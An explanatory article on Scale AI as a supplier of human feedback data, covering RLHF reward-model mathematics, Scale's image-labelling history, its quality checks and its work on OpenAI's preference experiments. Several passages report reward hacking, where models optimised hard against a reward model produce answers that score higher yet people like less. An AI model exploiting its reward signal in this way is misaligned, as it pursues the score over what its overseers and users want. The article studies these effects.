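# Scale AI as a supplier of human feedback data, and Meta's 2025 investment

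## How human feedback trains a model, and what a data vendor supplies

Scale AI is an American company that recruits, manages and checks people who produce training data for artificial intelligence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had been a Scale customer since 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025), which valued the company at more than $29 billion. Meta said it wanted to work more closely with Scale on data for its models and to hire Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, for its "superintelligence" effort, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). The news outlet Semafor interpreted the deal as a bet that machine-generated data would not be enough to win the AI race.

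Scale sells chatbot makers human judgments, recorded in a form that a training program can use. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made these judgments valuable.

### From a written answer to a score

A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text on pages from the internet. This teaches it a lot about language but little about being useful. If asked a question, a model at this stage may well respond with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this in a model it named InstructGPT.

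Demonstration data came first. People write good answers to prompts (the text a user types in), and the developer trains the model to imitate them. This works, but good answers are slow to write, and the model is copying people who may not write very well. Judging answers is easier. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

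The developer also collects preference data. The model produces several answers to one prompt, and a paid rater ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine answers at a time, which gathers comparisons efficiently because ranking four answers compares six pairs and ranking nine compares 36.

Comparisons by themselves cannot steer the training, since the model will go on to write a huge number of answers that no rater ever reads. The developer needs something that can stand in for the rater. This is the reward model, a second language model altered so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between these numbers and human choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

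P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater picks answer A. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A. If 100 raters compare the same two answers and 75 prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, so the gap that fits is ln 3, about 1.10.

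The training program finds that gap by minimising a loss, a measure of how badly the scores predict the choices. For a single comparison it is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen answer) − r(rejected answer))

and the program works to bring down the average over all comparisons. In the example, a gap of zero treats the choice as a coin toss and costs 0.69 per comparison. A gap of 1.10 costs 0.56, which is the lowest value these votes allow. Widening the gap to 3 pushes the cost up again, to 0.80, because the reward model is now 95% sure of A and pays heavily for each of the 25 people who chose B. Only gaps matter here. Add five points to every score and the loss stays the same.

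Real data usually have fewer votes per comparison than the hundred in this example. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues collected only one judgment per comparison in most cases, so their reward model had to estimate the odds from other, similar pairs. Their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences are consistent with one another. If raters favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the gaps between the scores add up, so the reward model has to predict 9 to 1 for A over C. People's preferences need not follow this rule. Lambert notes that they shift with context and wording, and that over complicated answers they can even form a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can reproduce. The reward model still reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own culture to one number.

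Then comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage consumes prompts but no new human labels. It has a well-known danger: the reward model is only a rough copy of the raters, and a model that pursues its score hard enough will find answers that score well and that people would dislike. OpenAI's remedy was to charge the model for drifting away from its starting point, the version trained on demonstrations. What the model maximises, apart from an optional extra term that preserves its older skills, is

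r(answer) − β × ln(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

where p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets how much drift costs.

The size of β affects how well the trained model reflects the minority of raters. At the optimum of this objective, training multiplies the odds of the model writing A over B by e raised to the power (r(A) − r(B))/β. If the gap is again ln 3 and the starting model is equally likely to write either answer, then with β at 1 the trained model writes A three times as often as B, matching the raters' choices. With β at 0.5 the ratio is nine to one, and at 0.1 it is 59,049 to one. Actual training runs stop short of the optimum, but a weak penalty still pushes the model towards nearly always writing an answer that a quarter of the raters rejected.

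### One job, from order to payment

If a lab finds that its next chatbot explains tax rules badly, it could hire its own raters, as some developers do, or use a data vendor, a company such as Scale that finds and manages raters for clients.

*Futures of the data foundry business model*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the purchase from the buyer's side. Lambert had bought this kind of data while at the AI company Hugging Face. Getting a vendor's attention depends partly on personal connections. The better vendors favour well-known clients, and often discount the first batches so that teams will keep buying. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, clients have to book raters weeks ahead.

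Lambert puts a typical contract with several deliveries at around $500,000. The largest orders cost far more. Meta reported using more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, its 2023 model. Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service* extrapolated from public contracts and estimated that they cost $6 million to $10 million. This is an outsider's guess, and it works out at no more than $6 to $10 per comparison. Specialist work costs much more per item.

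Once the contract is settled, the client and vendor agree on the guidelines, the written instructions for raters on what counts as a better answer. These can be long, with many priorities and difficult cases. For the tax job, the client and vendor might have to decide whether a clear answer with a small error is better than a correct one that nobody could follow, and what the chatbot should do when the user has not said which country they live in.

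Scale recruited workers through its subsidiaries, Remotasks for images and Outlier for language. Applicants take a test before they start. A vendor can keep testing them afterwards with gold tasks, which have known answers and are hidden among the ordinary tasks.

A rater typically sees the conversation so far, two candidate answers and a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Small design details change the data. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle with the eight-point scale, without a tie, that the AI company Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. A rater who thinks two answers are equally good still has to pick one on the eight-point scale. Raters may also be asked about each answer separately. OpenAI's raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for made-up facts, harmful advice, sexual content and the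 like. Nearly every developer reduces the comparison to which answer won, so much of this detail never reaches the reward model.

Reviewers at the vendor then typically reread a portion of the work, return what falls short and stop giving tasks to raters who keep failing. The vendor sends the accepted work to the client, usually in weekly batches. Hugging Face's contract ran for six weeks, according to Interconnects. The team planned to spend the first weeks on calibration and hoped the data would be improving its model by the fourth or fifth week. It never got a meaningful gain on its tests, and had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in. This much waste seems to be normal. Lambert says clients throw out much of the first batches while they work out what they want.

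The client pays by the example, and the vendor earns the difference between that price and what it pays raters and reviewers. Interconnects reports hearing several times of vendors that delivered what they owed only after the client threatened legal or financial action. The standard terms often forbid the client to publish the data it has bought.

### What the vendor learns about its client

By the end of the tax job, the vendor has confidential information about the lab's work. It has the prompts, which may come from real users or may show what the lab expects its next product to do. It has answers from an unreleased model, because comparisons are most useful when the answers come from the model being trained. It also has the guidelines, which describe how the lab wants that model to behave. Even the order reveals a weakness, because a rival who heard that the lab had just bought 50,000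 comparisons about tax would know that its next chatbot was struggling with the subject.

A vendor usually serves several competing labs at once, so customers worry that their data could reach rivals. Interconnects says a buyer should start by demanding that the vendor sell none of its prompts to other customers. Vendors say they don't reuse data from one contract in another, but clients have few ways to check. After the Meta deal, Scale promised in *What Meta’s Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) that Meta would get no access to other customers' confidential information. A week later, *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) relayed a Business Insider investigation which found that Scale had left training materials for three of its clients in Google Docs that outsiders could open.

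### Where judgment enters the data

The preferences recorded in a set of comparisons depend on at least three earlier decisions about what to ask, whom to ask and which replies to keep. Different parties usually make these decisions.

The vendor helps to draft the guidelines and turns them into something raters can learn, but the client lab sets the priorities. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model was therefore aligned to the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. The model hedged too much, offering several possible answers to simple questions, and they suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They did not train a second model on different instructions to check. Outsiders are even less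 able to check such effects because labs normally keep their guidelines private, and Lambert describes the path from written specification to data to finished behaviour as largely unaudited.

The vendor generally decides where to recruit raters, whom to admit and which jobs to offer each of them. A different pool of raters may well produce a different score gap between the same two answers. A client can set conditions, such as a tax qualification or fluent English, or do its own screening. OpenAI tested the people that Scale and the freelance marketplace Upwork supplied, and selected them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. This is a sensible way to find people who understand the task, but it also favors people who already think like the client.

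The quality filter is the hardest of these decisions to see from outside. The vendor also controls this one day to day, although the client can reject a batch it dislikes. Some filtering is necessary because people click carelessly or paste in text from a chatbot. According to Interconnects, it has become increasingly hard to guarantee that purchased data contain nothing written by a language model. But a filter has to compare the rater's choices with a gold answer, a reviewer's opinion or other raters' choices, so on a question of taste it cannot easily tell a careless rater from one who disagrees.

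In the earlier example of 100 raters, if the vendor treats the majority's choice as correct, the 25 who chose B fail the check. Removing their votes leaves 75 for A and none for B. The loss then keeps falling as the score gap widens, so no finite gap is the best fit. A client who sees only the delivered file cannot tell that a quarter of the raters preferred B.

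## 2016–2022: labelling images for self-driving cars

In its early years, Scale mainly labelled pictures of streets so that self-driving cars could learn to recognise what was in them. It built its quality filters for this work, in which a rater who disagreed with everyone else was usually wrong.

Scale's founders, Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo, met while working at Quora, a question-and-answer site. According to *Alexandr Wang is now leading Meta’s AI dream team* (Goldman, 2025), Wang was 19 when the two took part in Y Combinator in the summer of 2016. The programme gives young companies advice and a small amount of money. They had applied with an idea for a healthcare assistant that would find doctors and book appointments. Guo told Sonny, in *Interview with Lucy Guo the COO and Co-Founder of Scale!*, that they spent so much time telephoning doctors that they had none left to build the product.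 They wished they could order human work through software, and decided to sell that service instead.

Their product was an API, an interface through which a client's program could send a task to a contractor and get the answer back within minutes. In Y Combinator's *Scale is an API for human labor* (2016), the founders offered to handle content moderation, data extraction and phone calls. Wang compared Scale with Mechanical Turk, Amazon's older marketplace for small online jobs, which he said was 40% spam. Clients there had to send the same task to several workers and take the most common response. Scale would vet its contractors so that clients could trust the first answer. Wang also expected software to eventually handle 90% of the requests.

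*Scale AI* (Sawhney, Maini and Schultz, 2025) gives another account of the company's origin. Wang had put a camera in his fridge to tell him when he was running low on milk, and found he didn't have enough data to train it. Both stories may be true, but the founders hardly mention training data in the 2016 interviews. Guo said at the time that companies were using people to do tasks they claimed their AI was doing.

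### Why carmakers bought labels

Scale launched an image-recognition service in September 2016 and one for self-driving data in June 2017, according to Product Hunt's *Scale*. To find customers, the team took a laptop from booth to booth at a computer vision conference. Wang (2017) reported in *Training Data For Self Driving Cars With Scale* that one of the world's largest car companies was a client by January 2017, but did not name it.

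Carmakers needed enormous numbers of labels. A car's vision software learns from examples in which somebody has already marked the pedestrians. Developers keep collecting more examples because new unusual cases keep turning up on streets, such as a man in a costume or a sofa in the road, and missing one can kill somebody. VentureBeat's *Scale raises $18 million to label data from autonomous car companies* cited a projection that the average self-driving vehicle would generate over 300 terabytes of data a year. Google and Facebook could afford large labelling teams of their own, but most companies working on cars had less reason to build one.

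In 2018 Scale AI named GM Cruise, Lyft, Zoox and nuTonomy among its clients, and said it had labelled more than 200,000 miles of driving data. It also called itself the industry standard, a claim that no outsider seems to have checked. Lyft, at least, depended heavily on its labels. Anantha Kancherla, who ran self-driving software at Lyft, said Scale was "basically providing the ground truth for our perception systems". Ground truth is the set of answers that a developer treats as correct when training and testing a model. If Scale's raters had consistently marked parked motorcycles as bicycles, Lyft's software would have learned the same mistake, and tests based on Scale's labels would not have caught it.

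### Boxes, outlines and laser scans

The simplest job was to draw a tight rectangle around every car and pedestrian in a photograph. Wang said Scale had adjusted its tests so that raters had to place boxes to within a pixel. This precision matters more for distant objects because they appear smaller. A common way to compare two boxes is to divide the area they share by the total area they cover. If a rater draws a box 100 pixels wide around a nearby car and places it one pixel too far to the left, the score is 98%. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide, the same error gives a score of 82%.

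Some clients wanted outlines instead, with every pixel assigned to a category such as road, pavement, vehicle or person. This is called semantic segmentation, and it takes far longer than drawing boxes.

In February 2018 Scale added laser scans to the data it labelled (Harris, 2018, *Sensor Fusion Annotation autonomous vehicle API launches*). A LIDAR sensor times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points in three dimensions. The rater finds the points that belong to a car and fits a block around them. The block needs seven numbers (three for position, three for size and one for the direction the car is facing), while a flat box needs four (two for position and two for size). In Scale AI's sample order for this work, raters were to label every car, pedestrian and cyclist within 30 metres in each frame.

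Raters often started with labels that a model had already made. On a sales page, Scale AI said that its own model labelled each driving task first and that people then reviewed the result, depending on how confident the model was. People and software then made further checks. Reviewers could therefore spend most of their time on the cases where the model was less confident. The company also claimed that this mixture was more accurate than people or software alone. That may well be true on average, though a tired reviewer can easily accept a plausible box that is slightly wrong.

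By 2021, raters did some of Scale's labelling with a tool called Autosegment. The rater drew a box around an object, and a model traced the object's outline inside it. Scale AI said the tool made this work 30% faster.

### How speed became profit

Scale charged by the piece. TrustRadius' *Scale Rapid Pricing Overview* lists the prices of its self-service product:

| Data | Base price | Price per annotation |
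|---|---|---|
| Image | 2 cents per image | 6 cents |
| Video | 13 cents per frame | 3 cents |
| LIDAR | 50 cents per sequence | 15 cents |

A photograph with ten marked objects cost 62 cents, and a LIDAR sequence with ten annotations cost $2. Large clients signed annual contracts and got discounts.

If Scale's costs depend on the hours people work, its profit depends on how many labels they finish in an hour. Leaving out the small base price,

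gross margin = 1 − w / (p × n)

where w is the cost of an hour's labour including checks, p is the price per label and n is the number of accepted labels per hour. Suppose labour costs $3 an hour and each label sells for 6 cents. (The $3 is made up for the example.) At 100 labels an hour, Scale takes in $6 and keeps half. A tool that raises output by 30% brings in $7.80 for the same labour, and the margin rises to 62%.

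Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put Scale's actual gross margin above 50% and expected better pre-labelling to help the business in this way. Scale did not always keep the gain, though. In 2016 Guo described its prices as cost plus a percentage, so faster work would make labels cheaper for the client. Wang reported in 2017 that Scale had made its tool faster, partly by loading the next image before the rater asked for it, and had passed the savings on to customers. Raters paid per label could also earn more with a faster tool, at least until the company cut the rate per label.

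### How Scale checked the work

Scale advertised accuracy of over 95% for LIDAR. If this means that raters labelled 19 out of 20 objects correctly, and errors fell at random, only about 60% of scenes with ten objects would have had no mistakes. Scale needed ways to find bad labels without paying an expert to check everything.

The labelling process started with the instructions. Sawhney and colleagues describe a more recent version, in which the client writes rules with examples of good and bad labels and then sends a small calibration batch. Raters' mistakes on this batch show where the rules are unclear, and the client rewrites those rules before ordering in bulk.

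Raters took online tests before joining a project. Most of the public detail about their work after that comes from Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a November 2019 company post. Scale's quality staff usually wrote gold tasks (tasks with known correct answers) by hand, and Scale could withhold the work of anyone who scored below the required level on them.

A short test can fail careful raters and pass careless ones. Suppose a careful rater gets 95% of tasks right, a careless one gets 80%, and the pass mark is 18 out of 20. The careful rater will fail about 8% of the time, and the careless one will pass about 21% of the time. With 50 gold tasks and a pass mark of 45, these figures fall to about 4% and 5%, but the company pays for every gold task and gets no new label from it. Scale first mixed in gold tasks at a fixed rate, but found that it took too long to notice when a rater's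 work got worse. It later sent more gold tasks to raters whose accuracy seemed to be slipping.

Scale also gave most tasks to more than one person, despite Wang's original promise about the first answer. In some projects several raters worked on the same item separately, and in others each rater checked the previous one's work. If three people each have a 5% chance of mistaking a cyclist for a pedestrian, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. The benefit is smaller when they all misread the same vague rule or trust the same faulty pre-label. Scale then compared each rater's work with the finished version of the task to get another estimate of that rater's accuracy.

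Scale usually kept finished batches for a time before sending them to the client. Meanwhile, it learned more about the people who had worked on them and could send doubtful items out again.

This system works because the labels describe physical facts, such as whether there was a cyclist at the junction. When two careful raters disagree, a third can zoom in or look at the next frame to find out who was right.

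### Remotasks

Checking labels is expensive when every pass over an image needs another person. In the pricing example, three full passes would cost $9 for labels that sell for $6. Scale could afford so many checks partly because it hired people in countries with low wages.

Scale set up Remotasks in 2017 to recruit and manage labelling workers. Those it accepted could work from home or an internet café, and Scale could offer them more tasks when clients sent more data. In 2019 it created a company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, to run the platform in that country. Sawhney and colleagues put the workforce at 240,000 people across Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Scale later drew a good deal of criticism for the low pay.

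Scale gave Remotasks its own name and website. In *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), a statement responding to questions about the work and the pay, Scale said it had kept the platform separate to protect customers' confidentiality. This makes some sense, because a rater who knew Scale's clients might guess whose unreleased car had taken the pictures. But Scale had published many of those clients' names itself, and it gave this explanation six years after launching Remotasks. The separate name also made it harder for raters to find out which company they were working for, and critics accused Scale of obscuring the connection.

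### Investors and the first defence contract

Y Combinator invested $120,000 in Scale in 2016. In 2018 the venture capital firm Index Ventures led an $18 million round and reported that Scale's revenue had grown more than 15-fold in twelve months, to several million dollars. Guo left that year over what she called a "division in culture and ambition alignment". In August 2019 a $100 million investment from Peter Thiel's Founders Fund raised Scale's valuation above $1 billion.

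At the end of March 2021, *How 24-year-old Alexandr Wang grew Scale AI into a $3.5 billion powerhouse* (De Luce, 2021) still gave the company's value as $3.5 billion. Within two weeks, a new funding round had valued it at $7.3 billion. Sacra's *Scale* puts 2022 revenue at about $290 million, up 61% on the year before. This implies revenue of roughly $180 million for 2021, so the new round valued Scale at about 40 times its annual revenue. Scale had also begun contract work for the US Department of Defense in 2020.

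### What language models could reuse

Much of this was useful when AI developers began to buy human judgments about text. Scale already knew how to recruit, test and pay thousands of people and assign them tasks. Its software could show a rater two paragraphs about as easily as a photograph, and its managers had experience turning a client's vague wishes into written rules. It could still use gold tasks to catch people who were clicking at random.

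Driving data had unclear cases, such as a person pushing a bicycle, who could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. The client could settle these with a rule, and the choice of rule mattered less than having every rater follow it. Text raters often had no agreed right answer to find, and a rule can defeat the purpose of collecting their preferences. If a client wants to know whether people prefer short answers, but the guidelines tell raters to choose the shorter one, the ratings won't show what the raters prefer.

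Gold tasks are also much less reliable here. InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. If Scale had used one rater's choices as the gold answers and required another to match 18 out of 20, a conscientious person would have passed about 6% of the time, less often than the careless image rater in the earlier example. Scale had this problem in 2019, when OpenAI asked it for judgments so subjective that honest work was hard to tell from guessing.

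Majority votes have a similar problem when raters judge preferences. If 75% of people prefer answer A and 25% prefer B, a panel of three chosen at random will pick A about 84% of the time, and a panel of five about 90%. Adding raters therefore makes the delivered data further understate how many people prefer B, whereas it makes the label on a photograph of a cyclist more accurate.

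## 2019–2022: supplying human judgments to OpenAI

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI published three experiments that used raters from Scale, the last of which produced InstructGPT. Scale could return labels very quickly from the start. Getting raters to share the researchers' idea of a good answer was harder, and OpenAI did most of that work itself.

### A label in half an hour

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks. The version they used had 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Two of the tasks were to continue a short passage from a book, and raters picked the happiest continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The remaining two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily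 Mail.

Raters picked the best of four candidates at a time, because reading the original text takes a while and comparing more candidates makes better use of that time. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but two good raters often used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless rater could also easily pass the quality checks.

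A choice among four needs a slightly longer formula than the one for pairs:

P(A picked) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C) + e^r(D))

If all four scores are equal, each option has a 25% chance. If A leads each of the others by ln 3, its chance is 3 in 6, or 50%.

OpenAI wanted the labels while training was still running. A reward model that has only seen summaries by the original GPT-2 may misjudge the new kinds of summary that appear as training changes the model. The researchers therefore kept sending fresh samples to the raters, and refitted the reward model 19 times during each run. They asked for most of the labels early. After a fraction t of the training, the share of these extra labels that they needed to have was

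1 − (1 − t)²

so they needed 75% of them by the halfway point. If the labels fell behind, training stopped until they arrived.

According to Scale AI's November 2019 post, OpenAI needed each label within 30 minutes, at a rate of about 5,000 an hour. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) also gives a typical wait of about half an hour. At 5,000 labels an hour, up to 2,500 tasks would be waiting or in progress at any moment, and Scale could in principle label 60,000 examples, the number used for each of the main summarising models, in twelve hours.

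### Gold tasks without an answer key

At this speed, Scale had no time for its usual repeat checks or for holding batches back. It had to return each label as soon as one person had chosen an answer, so it relied much more on gold tasks.

Writing gold tasks by hand would have delayed OpenAI's experiments, and not every task had a clear right answer, so Scale built software to find tasks that did. For each new project, the software sent a small sample of tasks to several of the most trusted raters, who had learned the job from OpenAI's instructions and some examples the researchers had labelled. If nearly all of them picked the same option for a task, it became a gold task with that option as its answer. Once Scale had enough gold tasks, it opened the project to its wider workforce.

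This was a sensible way to handle honest disagreement. Raters could fail only on questions that the trusted raters found easy, and could follow their own taste on the rest. Scale AI acknowledged that the gold tasks were no longer typical of the project, but it only wanted to remove people who were cheating or couldn't do the work.

Some contested questions would still have passed. Scale did not publish its threshold, but if five trusted raters had to be unanimous, a question on which 95% of such raters agree would pass about 77% of the time, and one on which 75% agree would pass about 24% of the time. Each 75% question that passed would count against a quarter of the honest raters who saw it.

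Raters also found a way to pass the gold tasks without reading properly. During the project on descriptive writing, Scale noticed that quality had dipped and that people were spending less time on each task. The most descriptive continuation was usually the longest, so a rater who always picked the longest could stay within Scale's quality limits and earn far more than an honest one. Scale added gold tasks in which the longest option was wrong and gave them extra weight. A rater using this trick would score 90% if the longest option were right in 90% of gold tasks, but would score only 50% and get caught if it were right in half of them.

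Scale's staff also audited raters who were close to the cut-off, in case the software was removing good people or keeping bad ones. Every day, Scale had raters label a sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labelled. At one point, when OpenAI had no work ready, Scale gave raters tasks from a copy of an old project to keep them "warmed up".

Ziegler and colleagues say that Scale does not normally show customers these details. They also say that their label counts exclude the gold tasks and the work Scale threw away, so the experiments took more human effort than the published numbers suggest. In a short project, the uncounted labels could easily outnumber the ones OpenAI used.

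### A model that learned to copy

In the two writing tasks, raters preferred a model trained on only 5,000 labels to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for happy continuations and 86% for descriptive ones. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference. The researchers had also trained a model to score well on an automatic measure of positive writing, built from Amazon reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

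In the summarization tasks, raters preferred the model's summaries to ones people had written for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found this worrying because the model was mostly copying. It lifted whole sentences from the original 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A much simpler program that copied the first three sentences beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news.

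Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations: the guidelines told raters to penalise false statements but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, the copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained to imitate the human-written summaries was accurate on only eight posts and 19 articles.

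Raters preferred copied text to the human summaries, even though the researchers considered the human summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that raters wanted to work quickly and were following a simple rule, "if the summary copies, then select it".

The agreement figures fit this explanation. When two of the researchers chose among four Reddit summaries, they picked the same one 61% of the time. Two raters matched each other 46% of the time, but a rater and a researcher matched only 38% of the time. The raters apparently shared a standard that the researchers did not. On happy writing this was reversed, with raters matching researchers more often (44%) than they matched each other (38%). The evidence is not strong, because the researchers labelled only 100 items for each task and the comparisons with them have margins of five points. (The main text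 of the paper gives 38% and 46% as agreement between researchers and raters, but in the appendix those two figures belong to pairs of raters.)

Scale caught the people who picked the longest option but missed the preference for copied sentences, probably in part because the gold answers came from its trusted raters. If those raters also favoured copied sentences, the gold tasks would have rewarded choosing them. The gold tasks also used text from the original GPT-2, so they became easier to recognise as the trained model's output grew less like the original's.

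Speed made these problems worse, because OpenAI might already have trained on a bad rater's labels by the time Scale identified that person. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had finished. They couldn't detect the problem in the final tests either, because Scale's raters both trained and judged the model, a practice Ziegler and colleagues call "perilous". Although the 96% figure is good evidence that the model had learned to please these raters, it only weakly supports the claim that it wrote good summaries.

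The raters also had no way to raise an alarm. One night a programming error reversed the reward, and the model learned to write what raters had marked down. They had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model was soon writing nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They later suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as Toyota workers can stop the assembly line.

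Collecting labels during training improved the summaries but made no difference on the writing tasks. For summaries, raters preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time to one trained entirely on labels for the original GPT-2's output. OpenAI decided to collect future labels in large batches, with training in between, which gave everyone more time to check them.

### OpenAI takes over the training of raters

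*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of Reddit summaries, nearly the same number as the previous experiment. Scale was now one of three suppliers of raters, alongside Upwork and another labelling company, Lionbridge. OpenAI also managed the raters very differently, building its own website for the work and training them itself.

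The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters, talked through their disagreements, and used what they learned to write the guidelines for everyone else. New raters went through paid training, where some comparisons showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

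Before seeing the original post, raters had to write down what they thought each summary meant. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how sure they were that one summary was better. OpenAI paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison, so they had less to gain from shortcuts like copying.

After training, raters could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss a disagreement on a video call. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each rater answered came from a common pool, so that OpenAI could compare raters and show them where they differed. It dismissed the weakest performers. The 2019 paper acknowledges staff at Scale, and the 2020 paper acknowledges 36 contractors by name.

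Agreement rose, but the raw percentages exaggerate the change because random choices agree more often when there are only two options. A simple correction is

corrected agreement = (a − c) / (1 − c)

where a is the observed rate and c is the rate that guessing would give. Guessing then scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The table gives the corrected figures in brackets.

| Reddit summaries | Raters with each other | Raters with researchers | Researchers with each other |
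|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, best of four | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| 2020, better of two | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |

The researchers agreed with one another about as often in both years, so the task had probably not become much easier. In the earlier year, the raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with each other, but by the later year they did so at least as often. The 77% figure comes from a subset of comparisons that researchers had labelled especially often. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for all the training data, which is still a large improvement.

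OpenAI changed many things at once, including the pay, batches, training, suppliers and models, and did not test the changes separately. Another hint that discussion helped is that researchers agreed with each other between 65% and 80% of the time on most kinds of comparison, but about 95% on ones they had discussed together.

Better agreement here means closer agreement with OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgment, and hired raters because they could not do all the comparisons themselves. They warned that relying on their own judgment would be inappropriate for subjects on which people disagree more about how a model should behave.

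### What the better-trained raters changed

The new models were built like GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 70%, or 65% after adjusting for its longer summaries.

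The experiment also gives some reason to think the 2019 raters were partly right. The new raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary. The researchers examined 143 of these comparisons and looked closely at the 20 in which raters preferred the copied sentences by a wide margin. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The human summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the raters' choices were reasonable.

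On Reddit, copied text did badly with the new raters, although raters in 2019 had preferred the opening sentences to the human summary for 97% of posts. This suggests that the earlier raters had been following a shortcut there. But by 2020 OpenAI had also filtered out many of the worst Reddit summaries, so copied text was being compared with better ones.

Removing raters who often disagreed with the others did not make the reward model more accurate, and leaving out low-confidence labels made it worse. This suggests that disagreement among raters who are making an effort can contain useful information. It doesn't show that a vendor could stop checking for cheats, because these raters had already passed OpenAI's training.

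Taking the most common answer from three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still usually bought one label per comparison to cover more summaries. Each doubling of the data made the reward model only about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, so going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added a little over three points.

Although the reward model was more accurate, optimizing too strongly against it could still make summaries worse. Using an earlier reward model, the researchers trained a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. As the penalty weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, even though their predicted scores kept rising. Eventually, the higher a summary's predicted score, the less likely raters were to prefer it.

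The careful approach took thousands of hours of raters' time to produce the training data, and researchers also spent a lot of time on quality. Even 2,000 hours would mean raters spent nearly two minutes on each comparison, on average. OpenAI did not have the resources to collect an equal amount of human-written summaries as well, so the experiment doesn't show whether spending the same effort on those would have worked better.

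### The InstructGPT raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI kept this close style of management but moved from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. It used about 40 raters. Ouyang and colleagues state in their appendix that all were contractors, hired through Upwork or supplied by Scale, but do not say how many came from each. Scale's documented role was to supply people, while OpenAI chose and instructed the raters, who worked in its software. Commentators sometimes call the raters in-house, which describes their management better than their employment.

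OpenAI chose the labelers with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might upset someone, ranked several answers to a prompt, and wrote their own answers to a few sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their flags and rankings with its researchers' choices and graded their written answers from 1 to 7. It wanted a varied team but could not legally select people by background, so it also asked candidates which subjects or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

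The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on both flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The 75% mark was demanding, since OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other only 73% of the time on summaries and some of them might well have missed it on a similar task.

Yet the raters selected by the test agreed with each other slightly less often than a second group, which OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without testing (73% of the time, compared with 77%). The second group, which contributed no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the selected raters did. Much of the test concerned sensitive material, which appeared in only about 7% of the prompts used for the rankings, so the test may have made little difference to ordinary work. The second group may also have judged easier examples.

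In another check, the researchers divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the training groups' choices 72% of the time and the fifth group's choices 70% of the time, so they had learned mostly preferences that the raters shared. All the raters came through the same two suppliers and OpenAI's selection process, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public's preferences.

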